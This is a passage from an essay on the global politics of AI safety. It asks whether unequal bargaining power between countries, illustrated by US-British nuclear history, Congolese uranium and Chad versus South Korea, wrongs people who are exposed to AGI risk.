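China itself gets more attention. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Rachman thought nothing significant came out of the summit. Even so, Xi could put his concerns to Trump in person because China, unlike Chad, has powerful AI labs and nuclear weapons.

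Aguirre proposes that every country shut out AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Losing the European Union's market would hurt these companies, but losing Chad's would hardly affect them.

### Does unequal bargaining power wrong anyone?

A statist can accept all of this and still deny that it shows any injustice. Countries with rare things to offer get better terms, much as a famous surgeon can charge more than a new one. Nobody owed Britain a veto, so the United States didn't wrong Britain by persuading it to give one up. The United States may have wronged Britain in 1946 by withholding cooperation, but only if it had promised that cooperation, since Rawls's principles require peoples to keep their treaties. A country that was promised nothing has no such complaint. Governments can also improve their bargaining position. The Carnegie study points out that Taiwan would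 be worse off today if it hadn't invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

On this view, a hard bargain wrongs people only if it violates their basic rights. By Blake's test, Vandenberg's conditions wouldn't have coerced Britain either, because Britain had no right to American aid.

Cosmopolitans can reply that the teacher's basic rights are at stake. If she has a right not to be put in unreasonable danger, her government shouldn't have to trade memory chips for that protection. Suppose a landlord stores explosives in the cellar of a block of flats. He may rent the best flat to whoever pays most, but he can't discuss the explosives only with the tenant who supplies his electricity, because an explosion would kill the others too. Bargaining may be a fair way to decide who gets the best AI models, but what a country can offer has nothing to do with how much danger its people are in.

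A statist can consistently hold that everyone is entitled to basic protection and that governments should bargain only over what goes beyond it. But then bargaining can't fully answer foreigners' claims, because something else has to secure basic protection for people whose governments Washington can safely ignore. If securing it requires independent inspectors who must hear and answer objections, people in Chad need access to them as much as people in South Korea do.

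Cosmopolitans can also question how some countries got their bargaining power. Much of the uranium for the wartime bombs came from the Belgian Congo. The Congolese miners who dug it up were very useful but had no influence, because influence went to governments that could withhold the uranium, and the miners had no government of their own. Belgium controlled the ore, and in 1948 American, British and Canadian officials agreed on who would get it.

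Statists who believe in self-determination can condemn this, since colonial rule denied the Congolese their right to govern themselves. But then they can't describe the 1948 bargain as ordinary politics that wronged nobody. They would also have to ask how far past injustice explains why some countries have so little to offer now. It can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea, a Japanese colony until 1945, now makes parts that American AI companies need, while Chad, a French colony until 1960, makes none. Whatever the reasons for that difference, a farmer in Chad didn't choose them, and an AGI catastrophe would be as bad for her as for the teacher.

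Even allies that can bargain need promises that last. Roosevelt gave Britain its veto in secret, and Truman refused to put his spoken promise to Attlee in writing. A public treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to abandon, and it would address Goldsmith's worry about officials acting without a mandate. But the Trump administration has rejected international schemes to govern AI, so South Korea would have to persuade it to change its mind while Americans still needed Korean chips.
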